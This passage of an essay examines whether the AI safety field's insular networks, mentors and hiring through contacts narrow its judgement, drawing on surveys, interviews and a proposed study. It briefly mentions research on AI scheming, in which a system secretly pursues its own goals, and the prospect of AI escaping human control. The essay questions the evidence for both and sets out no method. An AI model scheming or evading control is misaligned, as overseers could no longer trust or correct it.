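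That kind of sorting could still narrow judgement within each company. OpenAI would lose the people most likely to object, and Anthropic would gain people who already agreed with its founders. This seems more plausible than a single mindset across the industry, though the evidence for it is a few dozen well-known careers.

### Mentors and acceptable methods

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, come closer to showing how training affects judgement. They asked researchers in AI safety and ethics about human-subject research, which collects data directly from people through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. It is one of the few ways to find out whether AI is eroding people's skills or manipulating them, but most safety research tests models instead.

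The team surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious four risks were, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. Governance specialists thought the risks were more imminent than the other researchers did.

Technical researchers and sociotechnical researchers, who study technology in its social setting, differed more over methods. For a distant but serious risk such as extinction, the team's statistical model implies that sociotechnical researchers rated studies with people 0.41 points more useful than other methods, while technical researchers rated them only 0.09 points more useful. Technical researchers also collaborated less across disciplines. This is decent evidence that people with different training want different kinds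 of proof, even when they agree on the danger.

Some interviewees traced the problem to their mentors. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects. Another was a doctoral student whose adviser cared about benchmark scores and building human-level AI. The student planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research and "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered to the student. A third wanted colleagues to accept her as a theorist, and she avoided human studies because she thought they would dismiss the work as something women do.

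The doctoral student had changed the work that others would see but still held the same view. Mentors may therefore narrow what a field publishes more than what its members believe. An official who reads only the papers would overestimate how much the field agrees.

But fear for one's career doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated its effect at 0.93 on average, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding. Most respondents worked in universities. The interviewees had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in human research than their colleagues were. Bo and colleagues didn't compare people by how they had got their jobs, so the study can't separate the effect of a network from that of a discipline.

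### Who checks the work

If members of a network share a mistake, outsiders are the most likely to notice it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the AI safety field gives outsiders too few chances to do so. Many researchers publish on LessWrong, an open discussion site, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This is a kind of sponsorship, though a stranger can earn that trust by posting good work on LessWrong.

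David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One typical answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability often rediscover existing methods. This is one of the few concrete harms of insularity anyone has identified, and it mostly wastes effort rather than distorting judgement about danger.

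Transformer also describes a more serious possibility, that researchers' expectations influence what they find. A group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research 50 years ago that exaggerated apes' ability to use language. They noted that most papers reporting scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The group took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it. Asking sceptics to interpret the same experimental records, without telling them the authors' conclusions, would be a good way to test whether the authors saw what they expected to see.

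In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for independent verification and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly, so the researchers weren't hiding their doubts. The results don't show that close networks are the cause, because Navaie coded the papers alone, was proposing rules to fix the problem, and didn't compare them with other AI papers.

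### Reasons to rely on people you know

An engineer who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon learns things that should not spread. A coding test can't show whether she will keep them secret, but someone who has worked with her for years may be able to judge. The same is true of whether someone will protect commercial secrets, or will use what they learn at a safety organisation to start a company that speeds up AI.

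This is a good reason to check people's character, but not to hire only from one circle. Governments routinely vet strangers for secret work, though the process is slow. Secrecy doesn't rule out checks by outsiders either. Navaie suggests four levels of disclosure, so that reviewers can examine work that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

The field also had few qualified judges for a long time. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics saw alignment as "very fringe". A funder who wanted an expert opinion on it in 2015 had to ask people who already took it seriously, because hardly anyone else had studied it. The network was therefore close partly because academics were indifferent. That excuse is weaker now that alignment is a popular subject in universities and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

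Trusting acquaintances is also quick. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that messaging someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. If a dangerous model is due out next month, a review by trusted colleagues is better than none, but the need for speed doesn't justify skipping an outside review afterwards.

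Another defence is that the network has often been right. *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this. Many members expected rapid progress in AI when most academics did not, and progress has been rapid. But one commenter replied that people could still reasonably doubt whether the movement had improved the course of AI, and that films had popularised the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier. Correctly predicting that AI would become powerful is also only modest evidence that the network is right about AI escaping human control, a prediction that is harder to check.

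### Disagreement inside the network

Members of the network argue a lot, which would be hard to explain if the network enforced agreement. Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and found more opposition to standard views, and a more divided field, than outsiders might expect. He asked them to give their own opinions without deferring to others, and to name mistakes the community had made. These requests may have drawn out doubts that people normally keep to themselves, in which case public debate understates the disagreement.

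Members disagree about both what to expect and what to do. Some think AI will match people within a few years, and others expect it to take much longer. Some take jobs at the leading labs to make the models safer, while others argue that this only brings catastrophe closer and that a large salary distorts people's judgement. The campaign group PauseAI wants development to stop. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the writings behind the most pessimistic views also inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

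Qureshi reports that the community is now also divided over whether joining the broader opposition to AI, in an alliance with unions, environmentalists and social conservatives, would distract from the biggest risks.

These arguments are mostly among people who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Someone who doubts that may never join the debate, and would be unlikely to get past an interviewer who asks about catastrophic risks. Some dissenters may also get more funding than others. Ahmed told Overthink that people who want to halt AI development are not particularly well funded, though she gave no figures. However, Transformer published a long criticism of the circle supported by its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

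### The missing test

There seems to be no study of whether people hired through contacts judge AI risk differently from people hired through open competition. Without one, critics tend to infer people's opinions from their associations, as the NIST staff who objected to Paul Christiano's appointment reportedly did.

Such a study would be fairly simple. Several employers could record who recommended each new employee and ask new staff, anonymously, to rate a list of risks before they start work and again a year later. If people with a sponsor already differed from the others at the start, that would suggest the network selects for certain views. If people with and without sponsors all moved towards the team's opinion during the year, working there would be the more likely cause.

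The study would need about 63 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation). The UK AI Security Institute, with about 200 staff, would struggle to recruit that many new people quickly, but several employers could do so together. They would have to compare people of similar seniority and specialism, since employers are more likely to find senior staff through contacts.

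Because a difference in opinion wouldn't show which group was right, the employers could also ask both groups questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether a new model will pass a particular safety test, and compare the groups' accuracy.
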